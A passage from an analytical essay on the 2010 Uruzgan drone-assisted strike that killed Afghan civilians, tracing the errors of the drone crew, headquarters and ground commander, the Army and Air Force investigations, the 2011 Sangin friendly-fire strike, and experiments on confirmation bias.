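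The crew kept looking for the turn that would prove the flanking theory. At 07:22 the pilot admitted that he did not know whether the vehicles would run south down a valley or come back towards the team. A few minutes later the sensor operator said the vehicles might have a chance to turn east in about a mile. Holder counts at least three roads that the drivers could have taken to Khod but did not. Each turning the convoy passed was evidence against a flanking move, but the crew responded by looking for the next one. Nobody named a point on the map beyond which the theory would be wrong. Holder points out that, under the broad American definition of "imminent", the convoy could remain a threat for as long as somebody thought it might turn back.

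### Forty-five minutes at a standstill

At about 07:25 the vehicles stopped for repairs, which took about 45 minutes. One man seemed to crawl under the pickup to work on its suspension. This stop gave the observers their best chance to see the passengers before the strike, because the sun was up, the sensor operator could switch to colour, and passengers were standing outside.

At 07:38 the pilot told the JTAC that the screeners had counted 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The JTAC asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. Without asking the screeners, the sensor operator suggested they were about twelve years old, "more towards adolescents or teens", and the pilot reported early teens. The screeners then agreed on adolescents, and soon reduced their count of adolescents from two to one. The JTAC said he would tell the commander, but added that "12-13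 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

He and the commander had some basis for this. They told McHale that they worked with very young Afghan fighters, some of them 12 years old by the commander's account. But in the reports that Gregory and Holder quote, nobody described a child holding a weapon. The JTAC had asked whether a child of that age could be a fighter, but not whether a Taliban assault force was likely to have brought two children along. Holder notes that the description changed in those two minutes although nothing on the ground had.

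To the men at Khod, who had no picture, "no females" could also easily pass for a finding that there were none.

Other viewers had noticed people who did not look like grown men, but still described them as men. At 05:46 the coordinator had read out a chat message saying that the Kandahar headquarters "called the little small guys midgets". Holder also quotes references in the transcript to "short dudes" and to men wearing jewellery "like a girl", but does not give times for them.

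The crew also found explanations for not seeing weapons. When passengers stood in the open without rifles, the crew supposed they had mostly left them in the vehicles. The JTAC then said he was looking for something bigger than an AK-47 assault rifle, such as a mortar. The pilot said they had not seen one yet. A few minutes later the crew discussed whether a mortar might be in pieces in the back of an SUV, perhaps with passengers sitting on the tubes. This was possible, but the crew had no evidence for it, because an SUV with a hidden mortar would have looked the same as one without.

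### The headquarters in Kandahar and Bagram

The special operations headquarters in Kandahar had the Predator's video on a large screen all night. A captain three weeks into the job was in charge of the room. The major who would normally have done the work was away helping to plan an operation in Helmand. The captain's commanding officer called him "barely adequate". Three officers senior to the captain were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale. He acknowledged the team's reports but did not question them.

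His replacement, the day officer, arrived at 07:35. He had once commanded a Special Forces team, and he thought the passengers were probably hostile. But he could see from the video and the map that they were moving away from Khod, and he was unsure whether McChrystal's Tactical Directive would allow a strike. He went to fetch the headquarters' lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, although staff normally called a lawyer only after troops had come under fire.

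Cowan arrived shortly after 08:00, having read a printout of the chat on the way. He asked for the straight-line distance between the team and the convoy, and a sergeant measured it as 12.8 km. Cowan then advised against an air strike and recommended a show of force instead. He saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video, the vehicles were getting further away, and a few rifles showed little in a country where "everybody has a weapon". Someone had told him that the Taliban prayed before battle, but he apparently gave this no weight.

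The crew had seen nobody child-sized on their own screens, so they doubted the screeners' reports of children. Cowan reasoned in nearly the opposite way. He thought that if an analyst could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young.

Cowan was less clear when investigators questioned him. He told them that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times", and that he took "imminent" to mean immediate. These statements are hard to reconcile with each other or with his advice. But the headquarters did turn away from an air strike that morning, which supports his account of what he recommended.

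The next headquarters up the chain, at Bagram, came close to the opposite decision. Its commander, Colonel Gus Benton, had been woken with news of a TIC. He told McHale that he walked into the operations room and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy said the team was right to let the vehicles come into view first. Benton disagreed. At 08:20 he telephoned Kandahar and had the commander there, Petit, who had also been asleep, brought to the phone. Benton did not give a direct order, but Petit understood that he wanted "lethal fires" on the vehicles.

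Benton thought the convoy was approaching Khod, so he believed time was running out. He had not looked at a map, but some time had passed since the call that woke him, and he reasoned that "obviously they have gotten closer, in my head they have gotten closer". The video showed vehicles moving along a road, which he took as confirmation. When an investigator pointed out that an icon in the corner of the picture showed they were travelling southwest, Benton said he had missed it.

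Benton and Cowan both started watching the same video late, so neither had spent the night growing suspicious. Benton had been told of a fight and saw what he expected. Cowan asked for a measurement that could have counted for or against a strike. A fresh observer is useful only if he checks something, preferably something that does not depend on interpreting blurred figures.

Estimates of how long the convoy would take to cover the distance also differed. The lieutenant leading the helicopters thought it would have needed at least a couple of hours to reach Khod, and another pilot said about three. The fires officer estimated 35 to 45 minutes. The ground force commander believed it could reach him in 15 to 20. To cover 12.8 km in 20 minutes, the vehicles would have needed to average 38 km/h in a straight line. They had picked up speed since dawn, but earlier they had rarely exceeded 16 km/h,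 and the roads were not straight.

Petit told McHale that he had been close to panic after Benton's call and had relaxed when he heard how far away the vehicles were. An officer from another special operations unit in Kandahar then called. His unit had also been watching the convoy, and he offered Apache attack helicopters to force it to stop so that soldiers could search it and question the passengers. The fires officer preferred to keep following the vehicles and see whom they met. Petit worried that the vehicles might reach a compound, where the Tactical Directive would make it harder to act, so he agreed to the stop and search.

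This was the only plan that morning that would have shown who was in the SUV before anyone fired on it, but the commander at Khod did not know about the plan.

### The commander decides

By then the commander was more certain that an attack was coming. At 07:44 the JTAC reported a radio call for all Taliban fighters to start moving and come together. He suspected that one of the groups talking was in the vehicles but could not confirm it. Soldiers around Khod saw women and children leaving their villages, a common sign of a coming fight, and the commander could hear an Afghan checkpoint to the south exchanging fire with insurgents.

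All of this made an attack on Khod more likely, but almost none of it concerned the three vehicles. The exception came at about 08:06, when the JTAC passed on "special intelligence" that a group was trying to join another force from a village to the south. Gregory could not trace its source. The commander took the group to be the convoy and concluded that it was moving to finish encircling his men. The JTAC had asked the crew an hour earlier to tell him if the vehicles turned, and he now wanted to know "as soon as" they did.

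According to a narrative reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), the commander also took the turn away as a sign that the convoy carried a senior Taliban leader. The blog is a weak source, but the JTAC told McHale something similar. The commander denied it. He could order a strike in self-defence on his own authority, but one aimed at a particular leader would have needed approval from above.

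At 08:18 the JTAC told the Predator's crew that the helicopters might attack the vehicles and leave the drone's missile for a "clean-up shot". The commander said he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to clear the attack. The day officer insisted that no such report had arrived and said "we would have stopped that". McHale's team could not determine which account was correct, because the last pre-strike report they had was from 06:50.

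The headquarters in Kandahar could not call the commander directly to explain its own plan because, according to the fires officer, the team probably kept its main satellite radio switched off to save the batteries. To reach him, the headquarters had to type a message to the Predator's crew, who would radio the JTAC, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. The fires officer also believed that the Kiowas were there for a fight at Khod, not to attack the convoy. Petit and his staff therefore thought they had time, although the commander believed there was almost none left.

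### The attack

For most of the morning, the two Kiowas had held south of the convoy because the JTAC had told them to stay "out of earshot" so that the passengers would not notice them. Their crews could not receive the drone's video and had followed the vehicles' progress by radio. According to Dead Wild Roses, they heard that at least three weapons and 21 military-age males had been positively identified and that they were clear to engage, but nobody told them about adolescents or children.

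The commander had wanted helicopters partly because their crews could fly low and slow and identify people much better than a jet crew could. But he also wanted surprise, and the convoy's passengers would hear a helicopter that came close enough for its crew to see faces. The team kept the Kiowas hidden until the attack, and so gave up the best available look at the passengers.

A safety observer joined the Predator's crew at Creech shortly before the strike. He described his role as a safety mechanism and a "sanity check", which included making sure the rules of engagement had been met. He had no military lawyer on site to consult, and the helicopters would fire first in any case.

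The JTAC cleared the helicopters to attack at 08:43. Two or three minutes later, they struck the convoy on open road near the Khotal Chowzar pass and destroyed all three vehicles. The screeners, who had reported that the convoy was leaving, were astonished to see the first vehicle hit.

Accounts of the convoy's distance from Khod vary. The Los Angeles Times gives seven miles (about 11 km), one of McHale's investigators said 15 km, and Holder gives 12 km in one place and 21 km in another. Some of the differences may come from measuring along the road instead of in a straight line. By any of these figures, the convoy was at least about twice as far from Khod as when the gunship first reported it.

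After the first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were among the passengers, and stopped firing, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The survivors surrendered and stayed near the vehicles without shooting back. This confused the Predator's crew, who had spent part of the morning planning how to chase people escaping from the wreckage.

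Someone reported women within six minutes of the strike, and within 25 minutes the watchers had identified children, using the same drone that had followed the convoy since 05:09. Seeing them was easier in full daylight with the survivors out of the vehicles. But passengers had also stood outside in daylight during the long repair stop, when the screeners counted no females. This time, the helicopter crews' sighting and the survivors' behaviour had given viewers a reason to look for women.

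The Predator's crew searched the ground for weapons and found none. Later assessments found no evidence that anyone in the convoy was hostile. Some of the passengers were travelling to medical appointments.

Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, the upper limit in the U.S. Forces-Afghanistan statement. According to Holder, the American investigation counted 15 or 16 deaths. Even the lowest death count, added to the 12 wounded, gives 27 people. At the repair stop, the screeners had counted 23 people in the whole convoy, and the sensor operator had counted 24 or 25.

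## What the Army investigation found, and what remains disputed

People watching the drone's video saw women and children within half an hour of the strike, but coalition headquarters in Kabul did not learn of civilian casualties until the early evening. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died. A surgeon treating survivors passed the news up the chain of command about 12 hours after the strike. The Los Angeles Times attributes the delay to two command posts, one run by special forces and the other by conventional troops.

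General McChrystal ordered an investigation within hours of hearing of the strike and appointed Major General Timothy McHale, his deputy commander for support, to lead it. Geographical Imaginations reports that McHale's instructions ran to three pages and that five senior officers helped him question witnesses and advised him on ground combat, aviation and special operations. His two senior lawyers also sat in. The inquiry was a fact-finding investigation under Army Regulation (AR) 15-6. The Army classed it as informal, meaning that it accused nobody in particular and did not have to follow the rules of a criminal trial. Witnesses still made sworn statements, and McHale could make a finding only if the evidence made it more likely than not.

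The regulations barred the Army's investigating officer from considering similar strikes. They also allowed him to criticise the Air Force's drone crew but not to recommend punishing them.

The investigators flew to Kandahar on 22 February and interviewed witnesses until 8 March, building a timeline that stretched 66 feet around the walls of a hangar. Holder counts 57 interviews in the file. The witnesses included members of the Special Forces team, the aircrews, military lawyers and screeners. The investigators also questioned survivors in hospital.

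The file contains no testimony from the mission intelligence coordinator or from either of the two sensor operators who took turns at the drone's camera. Gregory thinks the team most likely never interviewed the sensor operators. Their squadron commander had told McHale that they worked different shifts and that arranging cover would take 48 hours. The missing testimony is the most serious gap in the record for explaining the crew's reasoning. The sensor operator decided where the camera pointed and led the resistance to the reports of children. The coordinator answered the screeners when they doubted that the convoy was flanking. Without their testimony, readers have only their remarks over the intercom.

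McHale delivered his report on 18 April 2010, and McChrystal approved the findings on 21 May. A week later the command in Kabul published a redacted summary, and most press coverage relied on it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested the full file, but the Pentagon refused until the ACLU went to court. The ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database* lists the file in 28 parts, with a release date of 20 May 2011. The Army held back at least 400 pages, the drone's video and nearly all of the typed chat. Even so, Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, praised the investigation as a model of accountability and transparency.

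### The findings

McHale was hardest on the Predator's crew. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and concluded that it had deprived the ground force commander of vital information. He thought a "desire to go kinetic", or use lethal force, had skewed their reports. He blamed a "Top Gun" mentality among the Predator crews at Creech, a reference to the 1986 film about fighter pilots. The safety observer who joined the crew just before the strike had made the comparison and testified that everyone there wanted to use weapons against the enemy.

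One of McHale's investigators had marked up the transcript to support this. He found 19 passages in which the crew seemed determined to confirm that the convoy was a good target, and 13 in which they had altered the screeners' assessments to match. He told the crew's squadron commander that, until after the strike, every suggestion that the convoy might not be a target had met with "pushback".

The squadron commander was wrong when he replied that the pushback was confined to the intercom and never affected what the pilot told the JTAC. The pilot had reported "possible" children when the screeners, in their messages as read into the record, had reported children, and he had not passed on their view that the convoy was leaving. But because the investigator was looking for passages that leaned towards a strike, his list does not show how many messages the crew relayed accurately, or whether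 they ever altered one in a way that leaned against a strike.

The squadron commander made a better argument in two later emails, writing that the JTAC "was already leaning extremely far forward" when the Predator arrived. The transcript supports this. Before the drone's crew had found the vehicles, the JTAC had called them bad and said he wanted to destroy them. McHale was not persuaded, and described the JTAC as "the most mature voice on the radio". Holder objects that McHale condemned the pilot for weakening the report of children, but did not seriously consider the JTAC's argument at 07:40 that a child of 12 or 13 could count as a fighter. Gregory concludes that other people had already interpreted the situation as an attack before the crew became involved, and that the crew then reinforced that interpretation. This fits the order of events better than blaming either side alone.

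McHale's summary may also have overstated what the crew kept from Khod. According to the Los Angeles Times, McHale wrote that the crew had led the ground force commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. But the pilot had twice told the JTAC about possible children, and the second time the JTAC promised to tell the commander. The finding is much stronger when applied to the convoy's direction, because nobody at Khod heard that the screeners thought the convoy was too far away to be flanking.

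McHale found that the two command posts had functioned poorly and failed to give the ground force commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The published summary names one as the special operations headquarters at Bagram, but the name of the other is blacked out. The full file criticizes the headquarters in Kandahar at length.

McHale criticized the ground force commander less harshly. He found that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were going or what they were likely to do. He also called the request for an AirTIC an "improper declaration", because it could draw aircraft away from troops who were actually under fire. But he praised the captain's "tactical patience" in letting the situation develop for hours, and wrote that the drone crew and the command posts had wasted the time this gave them.

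The captain only partly deserves this praise. He held his fire when the gunship's crew were keen to shoot, and a more impulsive officer might have killed the same people at 05:30. But he was waiting for the convoy to come closer and for helicopters to arrive so that he could destroy it. Waiting helps to prevent a mistake only if somebody uses the time to look for reasons not to attack, and he had not asked anyone to do that.

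McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but he judged that the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's Tactical Directive. He recommended action against three Army commanders and three staff officers. McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. The command did not name them. The Los Angeles Times notes that a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, whereas U.S. Forces-Afghanistan said the admonishments would stay in the junior officers' local files.

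The families of the dead received $5,000 for each person killed, and the families of the injured received $3,000. The Army made 23 payments for deaths, but the death toll remained disputed. Stars and Stripes reported that the American investigation had counted 23 dead men, while the Afghan cabinet had announced 27 deaths, including four women and a child.

### Training and vocabulary

McChrystal accepted recommendations for more demanding exercises before deployment, case studies, and a mobile team to train command posts in Afghanistan. The units involved had to relearn how to report civilian casualties. He also asked the Air Force to provide guidance on using drones and to conduct its own investigation of the crew.

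McHale also wanted to ban the term "military-age male" because it "implies that all adult males are combatants". Senior Special Forces officers who read his draft objected, but McChrystal agreed with him. The journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that the term and the thinking behind it were still in use.

The Army's later guidance also warned that "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent, according to Geographical Imaginations. An observer who reports that vehicles are "flanking" rather than "driving west" has already assumed that they carry an enemy with a plan. Neutral wording doesn't always prevent that assumption, however. The pilot's radio reports of the convoy's direction were mostly neutral, and the men at Khod still interpreted the movement as hostile.

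### The Air Force's reply

In a statement on 2 June, the US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff's admission that "mistakes were made" and pointed out that its drone had not fired. The commander of the crew's own wing convened the Air Force's inquiry, which Brigadier General Robert Otto completed on 10 July.

Otto accepted that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture" and listed their conduct as a factor in the incident. But he saw no sign of a Top Gun mentality and no "inappropriate bias to go kinetic". The Air Force released five of his 38 pages and blacked out all 16 on how the crew conducted the mission, so outsiders cannot judge his reasons. Each general was most critical of people in the other service or easiest on people in his own, which is a reason to rely on the transcript over either man's summary of the crew's character. But McHale recommended penalties for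 six officers of his own service.

### Belief or desire

The term "confirmation bias" does not appear in the command's statement on the findings or in the passages that Gregory and Holder quote from the Army's file. The investigator who marked up the transcript spoke of "a predisposition or proclivity", which is close to what psychologists mean by the term. McHale's own phrase, the desire to go kinetic, describes a motive and is closer to wishful thinking.

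Confirmation bias and a desire to attack cannot be distinguished from the crew's behaviour alone, because the crew both believed the convoy was Taliban and wanted to attack it. When the vehicles struggled to ford a river at 05:51, the pilot hoped the passengers would drown, and the coordinator hoped they would get out to dry off and show their weapons. Desire explains remarks like these better than confirmation bias does. It also explains the crew's evident hope that the convoy would turn south, which would have justified a strike.

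Other people who were less eager to attack also believed the convoy was hostile. The primary screener thought the dawn prayer was suspicious, though she had shown no eagerness for an attack. The ground force commander feared an ambush and thought the convoy was part of one. The crew's confusion when the survivors surrendered instead of running also suggests that their belief was sincere. People who just wanted to shoot and didn't much care at whom would have been less surprised.

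In a third account, Holder argues that the crew and the JTAC had settled on a strike and then worked to make it comply with the rules. They needed evidence of weapons, adult men and a threatening movement, so they looked for and discussed these. In his view, they focused on meeting the requirements instead of finding out who the passengers were. He does not accuse them of knowingly misdescribing civilians.

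This explains why the observers searched for these particular signs, which confirmation bias alone does not. It also explains how a strike on three carloads of civilians could pass an official legal review. Holder acknowledges that he has only one case and cannot say how common the practice is. His account explains the earliest judgment less well. The JTAC called the vehicles bad as he spoke of getting enough to engage, so he had reached a belief about them before any work on compliance began.

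### Where the screeners stood

Some accounts partly blame the screeners for the error. Major Keric Clanahan claimed in the *Air Force Law Review* in 2013 that the decision to strike rested largely on the analysis of a civilian contractor, the primary screener. Gregory rejects this, and the record supports him, because the screener's team had reported children and disputed the flanking claim.

But the screeners challenged the crew only some of the time. They agreed with the crew that they had seen two weapons, accepted "adolescents" in place of "children", and reported no females in a convoy that included women. They questioned particular claims but did not suggest that the passengers might be civilians. An officer who received all their messages would have had good reason to delay the strike, although some of the messages seemed to support it.

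### Overload, equipment and staffing

In January 2011, Air Force and Army officials blamed information overload. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a crew watching video while keeping up with dozens of typed and radio exchanges. On this account, the crew had solid reports of children but did not focus on them enough amid everything else. A senior officer said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

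Some research supports the idea. In Army tests, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often missed targets right around them. Researchers at George Mason University measured people's brain activity during a simulation of the drone crews' work and found signs of extreme overload as the number of drones and the pace of instructions rose.

Overload should make people lose messages of all kinds, though, and the crew's failures mostly favoured one conclusion. They reported a possible rifle at once, but disputed and weakened reports of children. The article compares them to an office worker who loses track of an important email under a growing pile, but the crew noticed the reports of children and swore in response. They also had time to slow down, since the convoy stood still for about 45 minutes in daylight.

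The officials' explanation is more convincing for people who had less time to think about the convoy. The night officer in Kandahar usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, although this was the main one that night. At Creech, the coordinator was handling several chat conversations, which may be why his second reply to the screeners did not address what they had said.

Missing equipment and broken communication links explain more of what happened. The commander could not see the video or hear from the screeners, and he attacked without knowing of the plan to stop and search the convoy. The helicopter crews were responding to a firefight that had not happened. All of this could have occurred even if everyone involved had weighed the evidence perfectly.

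Better equipment might well have prevented the strike. Gregory notes that troops away from their bases could read the military chat on rugged laptops, and with access to it the commander might have seen the screeners' doubts for himself. But people must also choose to pass information on. The pilot left out the screeners' assessment during a period when he was in regular radio contact with the JTAC.

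McHale found that everyone on the night shift in Kandahar, apart from the officer who arranged air support, had significantly less experience than their daytime counterpart. The director of the operations room agreed that the hours from 02:00 to 06:00 carried the greatest risk, yet he and the other senior officers were asleep. The ground force commander complained of a "huge communication breakdown" and said that on his previous tour, the officer on duty would have phoned him to discuss what each was seeing.

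The change of shift at 07:35 was close to an experiment, since the day officer saw the same video and map as his predecessor. About half an hour later, he had brought in a lawyer because the convoy was moving away from Khod. Inexperience therefore explains the headquarters' two hours of silence better than confirmation bias does. The night officer was just watching the convoy and does not seem to have been defending any view of it. But inexperience does not explain the mistake of Colonel Benton, who was on his fourth tour of Afghanistan and was certain that the vehicles were getting closer when they were driving away.

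Benton's call to Kandahar is also the clearest case of pressure from above. It probably made Lieutenant Colonel Petit reluctant to let the vehicles drive on under observation, as his fires officer suggested. But there is no sign that the pressure reached Khod. The JTAC had spoken of destroying the vehicles three hours before Benton called, and Petit responded to the call by choosing a search over an air strike. At Khod and Creech, everyone's fear of failing to protect the soldiers mattered more.

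### The critique of remote warfare

Other writers blame remote warfare itself. Jamie Allinson, a scholar of international politics, argued in 2015 that the category of military-age male marks everyone in it as a lethal threat, to be met with lethal force. Gregory agrees that the label was prejudicial but thinks critics have focused too narrowly on the drone. Allinson and most others relied on the crew's transcript, which covers Creech in detail but leaves out most of what happened in Kandahar, Bagram and Khod. Gregory treats all these places as parts of one dispersed system for seeing and interpreting what happens on the ground.

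An earlier strike supports his wider view. In September 2009 a German commander in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, ordered two American F-15 jets to bomb a pair of fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank, and villagers had come to siphon off the fuel. The pilots saw the crowd and suggested a low pass to scatter it. The commander overruled them and declared troops in contact, although he had no soldiers near the tankers and his base was about 10 km away. Christiane Wilke, who has studied the strike, calls this declaration an "enabling fiction". Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140.

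Distance from the target cannot be the whole explanation. In Kunduz, the aircrews overhead had more doubts than the commander on the ground. In the Uruzgan case, the men at Khod, who were in Afghanistan and in danger, were the first to call the vehicles hostile, and people in Florida raised some of the best objections. The lawyer in Kandahar reached his view partly from a poor copy of the same video.

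Figures on drone strikes do not settle the dispute. Drones released 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010, or 5.4 per cent. Larry Lewis, a military analyst, found in data from 2010 and 2011 that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. But a comparison based on which aircraft fired would count Uruzgan as a helicopter strike, even though a drone crew had watched the convoy beforehand.

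The critics are most persuasive about the terms and habits that observers had already adopted before 21 February: the label "military-age male", the broad meaning of "imminent" and the habit of equating PID with weapons. These help to explain why people in different places, some of whom never spoke to one another, made such similar assumptions. Confirmation bias helps explain why a person keeps a first belief, but it does not explain where the belief came from or why so many people started with the same one.

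### Repeated investigations

The Uruzgan strike came after almost three years of orders meant to prevent civilian deaths. Commanders in Afghanistan had issued tactical directives in 2007, 2008 and 2009, each after air strikes in support of ground troops had killed dozens of civilians. The third, issued by McChrystal, had some success. In the year after it took effect, civilian casualties caused by US and allied forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air strikes fell by more than a third.

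General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal, requested a classified outside review, the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Lewis wrote with Sarah Sewall of Harvard. Type Investigations (2013) reports their conclusion that the directives had not been fully effective. In Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis says that between 2006 and 2009 the military investigated each incident, changed its guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but similar incidents followed. He credits the study with ending this pattern.

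He is judging his own work, but his description of the problem is plausible. McHale could not have identified such a cycle, because the rules for informal investigations kept him from considering comparable incidents. The term "troops in contact" shows how a correction could fail. According to Sewall and Lewis, the military redefined it after the Kunduz strike so that commanders could not misuse it to claim self-defence. Less than six months after that strike, a request for aircraft as a precaution reached the helicopter crews in Uruzgan as a report of troops in contact.

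### Sangin, April 2011

Just over ten months after the command published McHale's findings, another Predator crew missed an analyst's doubts and killed two Americans with a missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the strike from a military investigation and interviews.

On the morning of 6 April 2011, insurgents ambushed a Marine patrol on a heavily mined road in the Sangin valley, in Helmand province. Lieutenant Christopher Huff had sent seven men to guard the patrol's western side from about 50 yards off the road. Walls and other barriers forced them further out, until some were more than 200 yards away. Huff did not know this, and told his base that all his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it.

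The Predator's pilot, at Creech, found three figures lying in a poppy field. He warned that they might be animals, then saw muzzle flashes and was sure they were the enemy. An analyst in Indiana, watching the same video, typed that there were three "friendlies" and that they were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He soon wrote that they were not friendlies, and then that he could not tell who they were, but he remained certain about the direction of fire.

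This was disconfirming evidence because the attackers seemed to be west of the road, so Marines would be expected to shoot west and insurgents attacking the road to shoot east. The analyst's message went to a mission intelligence coordinator in California and a trainee working under supervision, both of whom thought the men were firing east. The trainee asked the analyst to "double check" and did not tell the drone's crew about the disagreement. The analyst could not hear the radio, so he did not know that a strike was close while he was still discussing the point in the chat.

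Thirty-one seconds after the pilot reported the flashes, officers at the Marines' base ordered the crew to prepare to fire. They authorised the strike at 08:49, eight minutes after his report. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic. The two men were the first Americans known to have been killed by friendly fire from a drone.

The Marine battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures for drone strikes to avoid "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts like the one in Indiana. This was nearly the opposite of what the Marines should have learned from Uruzgan. But their troops often came under fire, and air support was supposed to reach them within ten minutes, so a check that took too long could also lead to deaths.

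Colonel Randy Newman's 381-page investigation put much of the blame on Huff and on two sergeants who had misreported their positions, but found nobody culpably negligent. Newman thought the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. The analysts said they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. That exception would have covered the screeners' reports of children in Uruzgan, but not a doubt about which way three men were shooting.

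Sangin is an imperfect test of whether the lessons of Uruzgan had been learned, because an unbiased crew might have made the same mistake. The Marines really were under attack, the reported positions were wrong, and the analyst had retracted his most important word. Yet the message that could have stopped the strike reached the mission intelligence coordinator but went no further, as had happened in Uruzgan with the screeners' assessment of the convoy's route.

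When the pilot later watched the recording, he could see that the flashes pointed away from the road. He could not understand how he had seen "exactly the opposite" while at the controls.

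## Why longer watching can strengthen a wrong first judgment

The people following the Uruzgan convoy had more than three and a half hours to notice their mistake, compared with only a few minutes for the Sangin pilot, but they became more certain of their first judgment.

Psychologists have found conditions in which a wrong first judgment persists even though more time usually brings more evidence, which should correct it. Two economists have worked out how little bias is needed for this to happen.

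### Pictures that come slowly into focus

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures of common objects that gradually became sharper. Some people started watching when the blur was severe and others when it was light, but the pictures sharpened at the same pace and stopped at the same degree of focus for everyone. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) reports that fewer than a quarter of those who started with severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started with light blur. The people who started with severe blur did worse even though they saw everything the others saw and watched for longer.

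Another of Bruner and Potter's experiments makes it unlikely that the viewers had simply tired of looking. Some people watched pictures sharpen from extreme to moderate blur, while others watched them fade from moderate to extreme. Both groups saw the same range of images, but those who started with the blurriest did far worse at identifying them.

Bruner and Potter thought people form a guess from poor cues and then have trouble giving it up. *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, a later study, adds a reason the guess comes so early. People constantly predict what they are about to see, and the predictions are usually right, so people rarely check them. When the picture is degraded, a wrong prediction can make the object harder to recognise later.

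The Predator's crew also saw their poorest images first, in infrared before dawn, and did not change their minds in daylight. The lawyer in Kandahar, who judged the convoy more accurately, first saw it after sunrise. Colonel Benton also started watching late, but this did not help him because he had already made a first guess.

Bruner and Potter's result explains only part of what happened in Uruzgan. Their subjects failed to recognise an object, which is different from growing more confident in a wrong answer. Rabin and Schrag suggest that the subjects may have stopped paying attention to new information once they had a guess. If so, watching longer would have neither helped them nor made them surer of their guess.

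### Mixed reports and rising confidence

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner studied confidence directly in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), with Army intelligence analysts instead of students. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues describe the design in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). The analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield scenario with three routes by which an enemy might attack. Each pair chose the likeliest route and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three rounds of intelligence reports and gave a new estimate after each round. Each round had 15 items, of which three supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

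The reports favoured neither of the two leading routes, but analysts tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had picked. A small rise in confidence would have been reasonable, because evidence for either leading route also counted against the third. An analyst who began with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent could reasonably have ended at 67 and 33 per cent after ruling out the third route.

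That does not explain how the analysts rated the individual reports. At the end they scored all 45 items by how far each supported or contradicted the route they thought most likely. They usually recognised contrary items as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often scored contrary items as neutral, and sometimes took them for deliberate enemy deception. Armies do plant false signs, so the suspicion was not absurd. But analysts who explain contrary reports this way have no way of learning that they are wrong, just as the Uruzgan crew could learn little from not seeing rifles once they had decided the rifles were hidden.

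Cheikes and colleagues repeated the test with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for the fatal 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. The more confident they were in an explanation, the more strongly they tended to rate the next round of evidence in its favour. The overall correlation was 0.31, where zero means no relationship and one a perfect match.

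The participants' bias was almost entirely in how much weight they gave each item. They hardly ever treated contrary evidence as support. Of 984 ratings of items that clearly bore on an explanation, only 14 pointed the opposite way from the researchers' ratings.

The Uruzgan crew fit this pattern when they weakened "children" to "possible children." The pilot's remark that a child who helped load a car was guilty looks like one of the rare reversals. Such reversals are probably more common with blurred video than with written evidence, because the viewer has to decide what kind of object is on the screen, while a sentence about a battleship's gun names the object.

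In both experiments, people chose their own starting belief, so their first judgment may not have influenced their later ones. Someone who already finds human error a plausible cause of accidents may, for that reason alone, favour it at the start and rate the evidence for it highly later. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning people's first impressions.

Rabin and Schrag describe a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which seventy undergraduates estimated the school abilities of a nine-year-old girl. Some read that her parents were graduates in white-collar jobs and watched a video of her playing in a well-off neighbourhood. The others read that her parents had blue-collar jobs and watched her playing in a poor one. Half of each group then estimated her reading level. In American school grades, the average estimate was 4.29 among those who saw the well-off neighbourhood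 and 3.90 among those who saw the poor one.

The other half first watched a second video, in which the girl answered test questions with mixed success. Their average reading estimates were 4.67 and 3.71, nearly a full grade apart and more than double the gap in the first half, even though seeing the same video should have brought their estimates together. The effect was weaker in reading than in the other subjects. The students had used an impression of the girl's background to interpret her answers, then treated that interpretation as evidence from the answers themselves.

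### How a choice affects the next thing seen

Experiments have found confirmation bias even in simple visual tasks. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, found it in a task that involved only small discs on a screen. These results contradict the psychologist Gideon Keren, who concluded in 1988 that the bias depends on a need for interpretation and does not occur in such tasks.

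Thirty people each completed well over a thousand trials. In each trial, they watched twelve discs appear one after another at slightly different angles, scattered around a hidden average angle that they had to estimate. After the sixth disc, they said whether the average lay to the left or right of a line. They then watched the other six and gave their final estimate with a joystick.
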